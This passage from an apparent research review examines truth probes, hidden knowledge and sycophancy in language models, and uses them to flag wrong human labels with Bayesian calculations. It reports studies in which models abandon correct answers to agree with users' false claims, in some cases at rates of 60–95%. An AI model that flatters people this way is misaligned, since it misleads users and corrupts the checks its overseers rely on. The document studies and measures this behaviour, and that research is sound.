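Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that for any yes-or-no property of the questions, some probe reads that property and has the lowest possible penalty. The proof shows only that such probes can exist, so the researchers also tested which ones training finds. They added a random word, "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of film reviews and looked for a probe that could tell positive reviews from negative ones. CCS and two other methods that use no labels dropped to 50% accuracy on the reviews.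 The other two methods had learned to detect the added word, as had many of the CCS probes.

Next they added a random opinion to each review from Alice, a character the prompt described as an expert. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive. This could mean that the probes find an expert's opinion instead of the model's own answer, but Farquhar and colleagues point out another explanation. The text contained the word "positive" or "negative" twice, once for Alice's opinion and once for the answer, and the probes may only have detected whether the two words matched.

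A third experiment avoids that problem and is closer to the case of an overseer. The prompt gave examples in which Alice answered wrongly whenever a text's topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. The model then had to identify the topic of a new text, without Alice's answer in the prompt. Nearly half of the CCS probes still predicted Alice's answer when the topic was a company, though they differed from the other probes only in the random numbers their training started from. The other two methods mostly predicted the correct topic.

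*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* also warns about using CCS on mixed data. CCS recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard questions when it was trained on Alice's easy ones, but only 15% when it was trained on everything, including Bob's questions. This weakens what was supposed to be the method's main advantage, that it can use unlabelled data.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the weakness to an assumption in CCS. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions of a question, the word at the end, but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge.

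### How many beliefs does a model hold?

Burns had foreseen that CCS might find a human belief, and he thought the problem was manageable. In 2022 he conjectured that a model consistently represents only a few "truth-like" features, such as its own beliefs and what a human would say. If so, developers could list them all and would need only a little more information to pick out the right one. He suggested telling these two apart with questions too hard for any person, where the human feature should give probabilities near 50/50 and the model's own should give probabilities near 0 or 1.

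That test would work for questions on which people have no opinion. It would work less well for systematic errors, because people who think the Earth's distance from the sun causes the seasons do have an opinion. On such a question both features would indicate high confidence, and developers would still need a known answer to tell which was right.

Farquhar and colleagues reject the conjecture itself. A model can better predict text from the internet if it represents the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, as well as various superstitions. All of these would satisfy the same consistency rules. Nobody has counted them, but the experiments with Noor and the oat milk showed that a small model can represent a character's belief alongside the facts. Burns could still be right in a narrower sense, if the model represents most of these viewpoints only when the prompt makes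 them relevant. With a neutral prompt, it might then represent just a few, although "what people generally say" would probably be among them.

A probe that reads popular belief could still supply the predicted human answer, which is the other half of the comparison. But mistaking its output for the model's own answer would shrink the gap between the two answers to nearly zero on exactly the items where overseers share a mistake.

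### Do probes follow a character's beliefs?

Two 2026 studies test this directly by having models play people who believe false things. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models. For each question, it paired a correct answer from the ordinary assistant with a false one from the same model playing a character, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. It then tested probes from earlier research on truth and lying.

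Most of these probes had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama-3.3-70B, but they could have achieved this by recognising the prompt, because every false answer followed a prompt that set up a character and every true one followed the standard prompt. When the team placed both answers after the character's prompt, one probe's AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.328 and another's from 0.862 to 0.438, while two others hardly changed.

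To find out what the probes were detecting, the researchers built tests in which truth conflicted with other properties. In one test, the prompt asked for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, but the correct answer was in round brackets and a wrong one was in square brackets. All but one of the earlier probes tended to score the wrong answer higher, apparently because it followed the instruction. The remaining probe scored 0.000 on another test, in which a character privately believed something false.

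The team then trained a new probe on simple facts, including questions where the prompt called for the wrong answer. It scored 0.976 when both answers followed the character's prompt, and 1.000 on all three tests of conflicting properties. The perfect scores are expected because the team designed the training data around those conflicts. The 0.976 is better evidence, since the training data contained no such characters. But on Gemma 4, one of the earlier probes was nearly perfect on the same three tests and still scored only 0.171 with the character's prompt. Something other than those conflicts must have caused its errors, and the same thing might cause errors in the new probe in other settings.

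A flat-earther's beliefs are unusual, and the prompt calls them up. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) comes closer to common belief by using claims that were once widely accepted, such as that an invisible aether carries light waves. It compares these with falsehoods on the same topics that people of the time would have rejected. When a model played a historical figure, a truth probe's scores fell less for the once-accepted falsehoods than for the others. With a prompt alone, this happened for all 15 characters.

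After the team trained Llama-3.3-70B to play the characters, the probe still scored once-accepted falsehoods below statements that were true both then and now. On a scale where ordinary false statements average 0 and ordinary true ones average 1, the falsehoods averaged 0.43 and the true statements 0.86. Training had raised the falsehoods' average by only 0.05, which suggests that it was already well above 0. This may be because the falsehoods were once widely believed, or just because statements about old science differ from the simple facts the team used to train the probe. Either way, a threshold set on simple facts could be wrong for popular misconceptions.

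Neither study covers mistakes that an overseer hasn't stated. Von Klinski and colleagues also left out every question that the assistant itself got wrong, so their scores apply only to questions where its ordinary answer was already right. A neutral prompt would have been enough to get the right answer to those questions.

### Hidden knowledge, or a misplaced threshold?

A probe is worth its cost only if it finds something that the cheaper readings miss. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, argue that it often does. For each question, they take every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer and count how often a method scores the correct one higher:

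*K* = pairs ranked correctly / all pairs

Gekhman and colleagues give the example of asking which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Two of the candidate answers were correct ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four were wrong, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the probability that Gemma-2-9B would write them put three pairs in the right order. Asking the model whether each answer was right, and ranking by the probability of "True", put five in the right order. A probe ranked all eight correctly. Gekhman and colleagues use the term hidden knowledge for the difference between how well the probe ranks answers and how well the best method that uses only the model's output does.

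The researchers measured *K* on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. Averaged over three models, *K* was 40% higher for the probe than for the best reading of the output. The difference was 57% for Gemma-2-9B, 48% for Mistral-7B and 14% for Llama-3-8B. On 9% of the questions, the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked it above every wrong answer once they added it by hand. No person or thing in the test questions had appeared in the probe's training data, so the probe couldn't have learned the facts there. Orgad and colleagues, whose probing method Villuri's team later adopted, had also reported that models sometimes encode a right answer while writing a wrong one.

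Villuri and colleagues reply that most such knowledge is not hidden very deeply. On their logic problems, the probe was only slightly better than the margin, and the difference shrank as models grew:

| Qwen3 model | Accuracy of free replies | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| 4 billion | 93.2% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| 8 billion | 84.8% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

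Comparing the probe with the model's replies would have made the smallest model seem to be hiding almost everything it knew. The margin shows that most of the information had reached the output and that the threshold was in the wrong place.

A misplaced threshold can't explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues, however, because *K* compares answers to the same question and doesn't change when a constant is added to all the scores. Their comparison also included the probability of "True", which is much like a margin, and the probe still did better. The two studies probably differ because the logic problems contain everything needed to solve them, while the factual questions require the model to recall something obscure. How much a probe adds may vary with the subject. In the larger Qwen3-32B, it raised *K* by only 12.5%.

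Villuri and colleagues distinguish three explanations for a model whose replies are no better than guessing. Developers can tell them apart by measuring the margin and a probe on the same questions:

| Case | Margin | Probe | What can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | ranks answers well | ranks answers well | a new threshold or worked examples |
| Concealed | close to 0.5 | ranks answers well | reading the activations |
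| Absent | close to 0.5 | also low | nothing that only reads the model |

The 0.6-billion-parameter model was mainly miscalibrated, with a little concealment. To check that their method could also show when there was no answer to read, the team described the moves of an ant on a grid and asked whether the ant ended at a given position. With four to six moves, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was almost nothing to read. With two or three moves, the scores were 0.587 and 0.704. The model had apparently worked out part of the answer, but some of that had not reached the output.

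The three cases describe sets of questions, because AUROC can't be computed for a single question. A model might be miscalibrated on school physics and have no answer on tax law, so developers would need questions with known answers from each subject they want to check. If the model has no answer, a difference between the answer read from it and the predicted human answer is mostly noise, and developers should not flag those questions. A low probe score doesn't prove that the answer is absent, however. Linear probes like these can miss an answer, and the model might produce it if it could reason first.

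### What a probe has to beat

Since a margin can achieve most of a probe's performance, anyone who reports a good probe should also report how well the margin does with a corrected threshold, and how well a predictor does using only the visible text. Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions and tried to predict which ones were correct. For the 4-billion-parameter model, ten simple features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, gave an AUROC of 0.947, while a probe on the activations reached 0.818. The models often failed by writing fragments, so the mistakes were easy to spot from the text alone.

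Tests built from popular misconceptions have the same weakness. TruthfulQA, a widely used set of 817 questions, pairs true answers with common false beliefs. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) reports that a classifier scored 0.731 on it by detecting writing style, because the true answers are longer and more cautious. A probe with a similar score may have learned only that myths tend to be short and confidently worded.

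*Judging by the Cover* (2026) tries to remove such clues by having a language model rewrite the answers so that true and false ones match in features such as the number of negative and hedging words. This is difficult because adding a "not" to a myth can make it true, as with the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon.

Researchers can also hide part of the input. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the logic problems, the probe's score fell only from 0.962 to 0.817. The probe could therefore do well using the activations for the conclusion alone, perhaps because some of the altered conclusions sounded implausible. When the false conclusions contained the same words with their roles swapped, removing the premises lowered the score from 0.915 to 0.592, which is much better evidence that the model had checked the argument.

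The correct answers used for testing need checking too. When the team scored the written conclusions by matching keywords, 15.7% counted as correct, but only 5.5% did when two other models judged them more strictly. A probe can do well on the looser scores by learning which keywords appear. Developers should settle on the probe, its layer and its threshold before the final test, and test it on kinds of question that were not in its training data.

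None of these checks separates truth from common belief. To do that, developers need separate results for the items that most people get wrong, as they do when testing predictions of people's answers. Suppose the popular answer is right on 80% of a test's items. A probe that reads only popular belief will score 80% overall but get the other 20% of items wrong. A probe that is right on 75% of both kinds of item will score lower overall, even though it does far better on the items that most people get wrong.

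## When the model's answer bends towards the person asking

Sycophancy means agreeing with a person's stated view at the expense of the correct answer. It is a problem for anyone checking labels, because a model that sees a label or a hint of the overseer's opinion may repeat it. But researchers can also make use of sycophancy by asking a question neutrally, then asking it again with someone's mistaken view attached. If the model is right the first time and wrong the second, it had the right answer available.

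### One question, asked twice

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, built such pairs from multiple-choice science questions. In one pair, the right answer is option D, helium, and the model chooses it when asked plainly. The second prompt asks the same question and adds only that the user believes the answer is B, hydrogen. The user gives no reason for this belief, but the model switches to B.

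When a model answers the same question twice, each answer can be right or wrong, which gives four possible outcomes. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, counted these outcomes for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, on the misconception questions of TruthfulQA. The user objected to every first answer with a remark such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" and didn't suggest another answer.

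| First answer | After the remark | Share | What this shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 31% | The model could find the right answer and kept it | That it would resist a more persuasive remark |
| right | wrong | 21% | The model could find the right answer before the remark | That it was confident, or still represented that answer while giving way |
| wrong | right | 11% | The remark led to a better answer | That the model had the right answer the first time |
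| wrong | wrong | 36% | Neither reply is evidence of knowledge | That the model lacks the knowledge, since a probe might find it |

About 41% of the initially correct answers ended up wrong. The result in the third row is partly due to the design, because an objection to a wrong answer is a useful hint.

The second row is the interesting one, but a single right answer may be a lucky guess. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) therefore asked the model each question ten times without stating an opinion, and kept only the questions it answered correctly more than half the time. A model choosing at random among four options would pass about 2% of the time, though one with a steady but baseless preference for one option could pass more often. Chen and colleagues instead swapped the letters and texts of the options, and dropped any question on which the model did not choose the correct text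 under its new letter.

### Where sycophancy comes from

Early explanations of sycophancy focused on human ratings. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. Models that learn from these choices do the same, so training rewards agreement even when the user is wrong, as Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) explain in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* This is a systematic error in the labels, and deleting the worst ratings may not remove it, because sycophancy can come from the overall pattern of preference data rather than any single example (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*).

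Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, also contributes. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) compared a model with its instruction-tuned version. On questions with no correct answer, the tuned version repeated the user's opinion 26% more often. The study also used plainly false sums, which the model rejected as long as the user offered no opinion.

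More recent measurements show large differences between models. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on questions from MMLU, a broad academic test, with a randomly chosen wrong opinion attached. The models agreed with the wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average, and individual models ranged from 46.6% to 95.1%. These figures include questions that the models could not answer anyway, so they overstate how often an opinion turned a right answer into a wrong one.

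Shapira and colleagues tested four newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. Half of these suggestions were correct and contradicted a wrong first answer, so the rates measure how willing the models were to change their answers in general. The models also had to reply with a single letter and might have resisted more if they could have explained their reasoning.

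### Detecting that a model is giving way

Several 2026 studies trained probes on models that were giving in to a user. Most of these probes detect the sycophancy rather than recover the right answer.

Genadi and colleagues trained their probes to distinguish conversations in which the model dropped a right answer from those in which it kept one. The best probe on Gemma was 99.6% accurate. Part of that accuracy may come from the wording of the conversations, because the attention heads with the clearest signal attended mostly to the user's objection and to phrases in which the model gave in, such as "You are absolutely right".

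The team then shifted the activations of those heads in the opposite direction. The share of right answers that turned wrong fell from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma, and from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama-3.2-3B. With random shifts, the share was 45.1% in Gemma and 42.7% in Llama, so some of Llama's improvement did not depend on the direction of the shift. Genadi and colleagues also tried a "truthful" direction from earlier research. It made Gemma's first and second answers more accurate but barely changed how often it gave way. Probes for sycophancy and truth therefore seem to detect largely different things.

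Duszenko studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In one conversation, the user mentions that a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village, then asks what happens where tectonic plates meet. The right answer is earthquakes and volcanoes, but the user suggests tidal waves and sedimentation. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, Duszenko measured

lean = log [*P*(right answer) / *P*(user's answer)]

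The lean at first favoured the right answer. It dropped from +5.4 to −2.4 at the fifth sentence, where the model brought up the destroyed village. If these are natural logarithms of the odds, the odds went from about 220 to 1 for the right answer to about 11 to 1 for the user's answer.

To find such turning points systematically, Duszenko cut the reasoning off before and after each sentence and had the model finish it 20 times from each point. A sentence counts as a sycophantic anchor if including it lowers the share of correct final answers by at least 50 percentage points. At the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, probes predicted an upcoming anchor with only 55–68% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. By the end of the anchor, their accuracy reached 73–78%. In these models, then, much of the agreement develops during the reasoning.

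A small neural network could also predict the lean from the activations, explaining 74% of its variation in a model with 8 billion parameters and 48% in one with 1.5 billion. Developers can use these predictions to estimate how strongly the model favours the user's answer, but someone had to supply the right answer to define the lean. For Falcon-H1R, a classifier that read only the text identified anchors more accurately than the probe (75.9% against 67.2%), while in the Llama-based model the probe was more accurate (91.9% against 76.7%). Duszenko suggests that sycophancy leaves a trace because the model has to suppress what it knows, but none of the experiments tested this directly.

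Overseers also rate things that have no right answer, such as the tone of a reply. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked whether giving way on a fact looks the same inside a model as giving way on an opinion. In their factual conversations, the model first corrected a false claim and then accepted it under pressure. In the opinion conversations, it first stayed neutral and then endorsed the user's view. They trained a probe on each type and tested it on both:

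| Model | Training conversations | AUROC on factual | AUROC on opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-3-12B | opinion | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | factual | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | opinion | 0.70 | 0.92 |

Gemma seems to represent sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about taste in much the same way, while Llama does not. Shifting the activations in a direction derived from one type of conversation also worked about equally well on the other in Gemma, but much less well in Llama. Developers who build a sycophancy detector from factual questions would therefore have to test it again before using it on matters of taste. These probes also read the activations at the end of the finished reply, when anyone could see from the text whether the model had given way.

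Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divide sycophancy differently, into agreeing out of warmth, to win approval and to avoid conflict. They prompted a model to show each kind and could tell the three apart perfectly from its activations, while a classifier applied to the replies was right only 57.8% of the time. This may help explain why a model agrees, but it doesn't show which answer is correct.

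### Does the right answer survive?

If a model's activations still contain a readable right answer when the model agrees with a wrong opinion, developers could recover that answer even from a conversation that includes the overseer's opinion. Wang and colleagues looked for the right answer by converting the activations at each layer directly into scores for the four options, as if the model had stopped there. In Llama-3.1-8B, a preference for the right answer emerged at around layers 16 to 19 when the prompt contained no opinion. When the prompt contained a wrong opinion, no strong preference for the right answer emerged at any layer, so the model did not settle on the right answer and then replace it.

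However, this method only detects information that is already in the form of an answer. To look for earlier signs, Chen and colleagues took the activations at the last position of the prompt when the question was asked without the user's opinion, and copied them into the run with it. In the same Llama model, this began to restore the right answer at about layer 12. The model fetches its answer only from layer 17 onwards, so the opinion was already present before then and affected what the model fetched.

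The team traced the user's opinion to a few attention heads in the earlier layers. Probes on these heads could read the user's answer but couldn't reliably read the right one. The later heads that retrieve the answer carried helium when the question came without a suggestion and hydrogen when the user had suggested it. A probe on those later heads would therefore give developers the user's wrong answer whenever the user had suggested one.

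Yet switching off a small set of the early heads removed most of the sycophancy and hardly affected accuracy on plain questions. With the user's opinion still in the prompt, the model could again find helium. So the opinion had made the model look up the wrong option, rather than erasing its knowledge or hiding a finished answer. Much the same heads were involved when the user described hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element" instead of naming the option, so the model was probably not just copying a word or letter.

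When the user asked "Are you sure?" instead of naming an answer, only four of the ten most influential early heads were the same. Several of the other six strongly encoded the right answer while the model was switching away from it, and Chen and colleagues think that these heads suppress it. But the model had given the right answer earlier in the conversation, so the probes may have been detecting a record of that reply.

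Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, makes the stronger claim that models detect a user's error even as they agree with it. In each of twelve models, Pandey ranked the attention heads by how differently they responded to a user's right and wrong beliefs, and again by how differently they responded to true and false statements on other topics. In the median model, 67% of the top heads were the same in both rankings. Switching off these shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with false beliefs from 28% to 81% but barely changed its accuracy at judging facts (69% to 70%). The shared heads apparently help the model avoid agreeing with false claims.

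That is good evidence that Gemma-2-2B treats a user's false belief differently from a true one. The evidence is weaker for the largest models, where switching off the shared heads did not have the same effect. Pandey attributes this to other heads performing the same function. Chen and colleagues object that heads found by comparing right and wrong opinions probably respond to truth rather than to the opinion itself. A response to truth would be useful for checking labels, but a signal that "hydrogen" is wrong identifies the right answer only if there are two options.

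The studies so far have read quite different things from their models:

| Study | What the researchers read | Does it give the right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Genadi and colleagues | whether the model gives way to an objection | no |
| Baez and colleagues | whether a finished reply gave way | no |
| Duszenko | how far the model leans towards the user's answer | no |
| Pandey | whether the user's claim is false | only with two options |
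| Chen and colleagues | which answer an attention head carries | sometimes, but often it is the user's |

All these internal results come from open models, most of them small. They give developers little reason to rely on recovering the right answer from a conversation in which the model has deferred to the user's opinion, when they could ask the question again without that opinion.

### A reasonable change of mind?

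A person who is unsure of an answer should give some weight to other people's disagreement. Shapira and colleagues argue that sycophancy is largely this sensible habit carried too far. In their tests, a false claim swayed the models far more when it was attributed to an expert or a textbook than when it was presented as the user's own belief. When the prompt gave a source's past accuracy as 20%, 50% or 90%, the models followed more accurate sources more often. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user.

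Wang and colleagues had found that a user's claimed expertise had almost no effect, at most 4.4 percentage points in any model. They tested older and smaller models, and the users themselves claimed to be experts, so it is hard to say which difference explains the disagreement.

Shapira and colleagues also told models that only an independent grader, never the user, would see the answer. The user's false claim shifted the answers by about as much as before. The models had understood the instruction, since they used it correctly in a separate task where it affected their score. This counts against the idea that they were trying to please the user at that moment, though a habit learned from human approval could persist even when the user won't see the answer.

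Finally, in each of two open models, the team set to zero the 1,000 weights that most supported agreement with users. The models became less sycophantic but also less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. A search that used only reliable sources, with no user opinions, found about a third of the same weights, whereas repeating the original search on new examples found 70–85% of them. The two behaviours therefore depend on overlapping but not identical sets of weights.

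Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, offer a way to separate them. They ask a model for a probability three times, first with no opinion in the prompt, then with a named third party's opinion, then with the same opinion from the user. Any reasonable response to another person's view should already appear in the second answer. The extra movement in the third is the part due to the user:

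user effect = log [*p*(user) / (1 − *p*(user))] − log [*p*(third party) / (1 − *p*(third party))]

The questions concerned uncertain matters, such as how a negotiation would end. The table gives average shifts towards the stated opinion, in log odds:

| Model | Third party's opinion | Extra shift for the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
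| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The user effect multiplied the odds by about 1.9 in the Llama model but only 1.08 in GPT-4o-mini. Most of GPT-4o-mini's shift would have happened whoever held the opinion. Atwell and colleagues also compared each model's final probabilities with those calculated by Bayes' rule from its other estimates. Sycophancy sometimes brought a model closer to the Bayesian answer, because the model had been updating too little and the user's opinion happened to move it in the right direction.

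The more people a model predicts would hold an opinion even if it were false, the less the model should change its answer when someone states that opinion. Suppose a model assigns a 95% probability to the tilt of the Earth's axis causing the seasons, and an overseer says the cause is distance from the Sun. The model predicts that 70% of people would say "distance" if tilt were the cause, and 90% would if distance were (invented figures). The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, so the model should lower its probability for tilt only from 95% to 94%.

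By the same calculation, a model that was only 55% sure of tilt should drop to 49% and switch to "distance" without any sycophancy. This limits what the second row of the earlier table can show. Shapira and colleagues, for instance, kept questions that the model had answered correctly once, so it may have barely preferred some of the answers it changed.

### Asking before the model sees the label

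Both readings of sycophancy lead to the same practice. If the model is deferring to the overseer, its answer is not its own. If it is reasonably treating the label as evidence, its answer already includes the label and can't serve as a separate check on it. Developers should therefore obtain the model's own answer first:

1. Ask the neutral question in a new conversation, with no hint that an answer is in doubt. Record the probability of each option as well as the choice.
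2. Save the result before showing the model anything else.
3. Ask again in another new conversation, adding only a sentence in which the user states the label as a belief.
4. Ask once more with the same belief attributed to someone else, to see how much of the change is due to the user.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) built its sycophancy data by first recording the model's answer to each question, then attaching an opinion that agreed or disagreed with that answer. Because the procedure compares the model's later answer with its earlier one, it needs no answer key and works on questions nobody is sure about.

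The neutral answer is the one to compare with the predicted human answer. It also helps to record, in log odds, how much the model's answer changes when the user states the label, because a switched answer can reflect a large change or a small one. Suppose that stating the label lowers the probability of the neutral answer from 95% to 40% on one item and from 55% to 45% on another, with all the remaining probability on the label. The changes are 3.35 and 0.40. A likelihood ratio of 1.3 justifies a change of about 0.26, so the second change is close to reasonable and the first is far too large. The neutral answer on the first item still deserves attention, and developers should keep the label out of any prompt about that item. On the second item, the model only slightly favoured its neutral answer to begin with. No study seems to have tested whether the size of the change helps to find wrong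 labels.

Reviewers can easily take these steps out of order through ordinary working habits. A reviewer might paste in the overseer's explanation, or ask "are you sure?" after an unexpected reply. The model may then change its answer, just as simulated students drop their mistakes after any correction.

A neutral question removes the influence of the person asking, but it cannot undo what the model learned from people's ratings. If raters rewarded the distance explanation of the seasons often enough, the model may give it to everyone, whether or not they have stated an opinion. Its answer will be the same with and without the label, so the comparison will show no sycophancy.

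## Combining the two answers into a flag

The simplest way to find suspect labels is to flag every item where the model's own answer differs from the label. *RLTHF* did much the same when it reversed human labels that a model's scores contradicted. But a disagreement only shows that either the model or the overseer is wrong. To help judge which is more likely, developers can also use the model's prediction of what people will answer.

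### The chance that a label is wrong

Suppose a question has two options, the model's own answer is A, and the overseer marked B. Either A is true and the overseer made a mistake, or B is true and the overseer was right. The probability of the mistake is P(A), the model's confidence in A before it sees the label, times the chance that an overseer marks B when A is true. The probability of a correct label B is P(B) times the chance that an overseer marks B when B is true. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the label is wrong is the first product divided by the sum of the two:

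P(A true, given label B) = P(A) × P(label B if A true) / [P(A) × P(label B if A true) + P(B) × P(label B if B true)]

Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2, and people mark B 90% of the time when B is true. If 60% of people mistakenly mark B when A is true, the products are 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. A label of B is then wrong with probability 0.48/0.66, or 0.73. If only 2% of people make that mistake, the first product is 0.016 and the probability is 0.08.

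The simple rule flags both items, but a reviewer who checked 100 items of each kind would find about 73 wrong labels among the first kind and 8 among the second. When people rarely mark B by mistake, a label of B is strong evidence for B, so a model that disagrees with it is probably wrong.

| Item with label B | P(A) | P(label B if A true) | Simple rule | Chance that the label is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
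| Tempting mistake | 0.80 | 0.60 | flag | 0.73 |
| Rare slip | 0.80 | 0.02 | flag | 0.08 |
| Tempting mistake, very confident model | 0.99 | 0.60 | flag | 0.99 |
| Rare slip, very confident model | 0.99 | 0.02 | flag | 0.69 |
| Tempting mistake that the model shares | 0.10 | 0.60 | no flag | 0.07 |

The human prediction matters most when the model is only fairly sure. When the model is 99% confident, both kinds of item are worth reviewing. If A is true, the last row shows a shared error, which neither the formula nor the simple rule flags.

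In odds form, the calculation is the same as for an overseer's stated opinion. A label of B multiplies the odds on A by the likelihood ratio P(label B if A true) / P(label B if B true), which is 0.67 for the tempting mistake and 0.022 for the rare slip.

*Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) extends the same formula to any number of options and uses it to classify images. It takes P(A) from an image classifier and the other probabilities from a confusion matrix, a table of how often people give each answer for each true category. In one example, a person labelled a picture of a bear "dog". The classifier gave "bear" a probability of 78%, and including the person's label lowered that only to 74%.

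On one set of images, people were wrong 4.6% of the time, the classifier 6.1% and the combination 2.9%. On a second, noisier set, the figures were 10.0%, 11.1% and 6.6%. The combination could therefore correct people's mistakes even though the classifier was less accurate than they were. But the matrix gave every image of a bear the same chance of being called a dog by people. Finding the questions that tempt people into a mistake requires a separate prediction for each question, and this experiment did not test predictions of that kind.

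### Conditions for trusting the figure

P(A) has to come from the neutral question, asked before the model sees the label. Otherwise the label counts twice. In the tempting example, a model that had already used the label properly would give A a probability of 0.73. Putting 0.73 back into the formula would lower it to 0.64, and a wrong label might escape review.

P(A) must also be calibrated, which means that about 80% of the answers the model assigns a probability of 80% are right. If only half of those answers are right, P(A) should be 0.5, and the chance that the label on the tempting item is wrong falls from 0.73 to 0.40. Kerrigan and colleagues showed the effect of confidence by changing how confident their classifiers were without changing which category they ranked first. Overconfidence moved the combination's error rate towards the classifier's, because the human label could rarely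 change the result, while underconfidence moved it towards the human error rate. With as few as ten images of known category, they could estimate the settings well enough for the combination to beat both the person and the classifier.

A model can be well calibrated on average but overconfident on items with a tempting mistake. Suppose a model gives 80% to its answer on each of 100 items and is right on 80 of them. It is right on 60% of the 50 items with a tempting mistake and on all of the other 50. For the tempting items, P(A) should be 0.6 instead of 0.8, and a label of B is wrong with probability 0.50. Developers should therefore check calibration separately on questions where the model expects many people to err.

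The third requirement is a prediction of what people will say *given each possible truth*. An ordinary forecast of the labels averages over the possible truths. For the rare slip, it would give B a share of 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.9, or about 20%. It would also give B 20% if a fifth of people marked B whether or not it was true. The label would then carry no information about the answer, and a label of B would be wrong with probability 0.80 instead of 0.08. The gap between the model's own answer and the ordinary forecast is close to zero in both examples, so the gap alone can't distinguish them.

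The ordinary forecast is more useful when it differs from the model's own answer. In the tempting-mistake example, it gives a 66% chance that people will choose B, while the model gives only a 20% chance that B is correct. If people mark B at least as often when it is true as when it is false, the chance that a B label is wrong is between 0.70 and 0.80. A small gap can't show that a label is right, but a large one can support a flag even without a separate forecast for each possible true answer.

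Developers could ask the model to predict people's answers in two separate questions, telling it to suppose that A is correct in one and that B is correct in the other. The second may be hard to answer. If distance from the Sun did cause the seasons, schools would teach it and more people would choose it, but it is unclear how many more. Mentioning the supposed truth might also bias the prediction towards it. Developers could instead collect questions with known answers and similarly tempting options, then count how often people choose the tempting option when it is right and when it is wrong. No published study seems to have compared these methods for language models.

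Finally, the formula must account for how much the overseer knows that the model doesn't. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in the method of Kerrigan and colleagues. If a classifier has already used all the information in an image, the opinion of a person who saw only that image adds nothing. But the method relies on a confusion matrix averaged over many images, so it still counts the opinion as new evidence, which makes the combined probabilities too extreme.

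On one of the image sets that Kerrigan and colleagues had used, the best-calibrated version of the classifier never gave the best combination. Better calibration did improve the combination when the team simulated a doctor who knew only a patient's age, sex and the site of a skin lesion, while the classifier was given only the picture. An overseer who has read the same sources as the model is more like the person looking at the same image as the classifier, but one with a patient's notes or local knowledge can correct the model on points that were missing from its information.

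### Estimating error rates without an answer key

The formula resembles a much older method for combining several people's labels. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a way to estimate how often doctors made errors in patients' records when nobody knew the true entries. The model uses the overall frequency of each true answer and a confusion matrix for each annotator. To fit it, a computer guesses the true answers, uses the guess to estimate each annotator's error rates, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates stop changing much.

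Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example with two categories, the first of which accounts for 20% of items. Three annotators label one item 1, 1 and 2. Their chances of giving those labels are 0.75, 0.65 and 0.1 if the true category is 1, and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8 if it is 2. Multiplying by the frequencies gives

category 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975

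category 2: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768

Two of the three annotators chose category 1, but its probability is only 0.11 because the third annotator is the most reliable and category 2 is more common to begin with.

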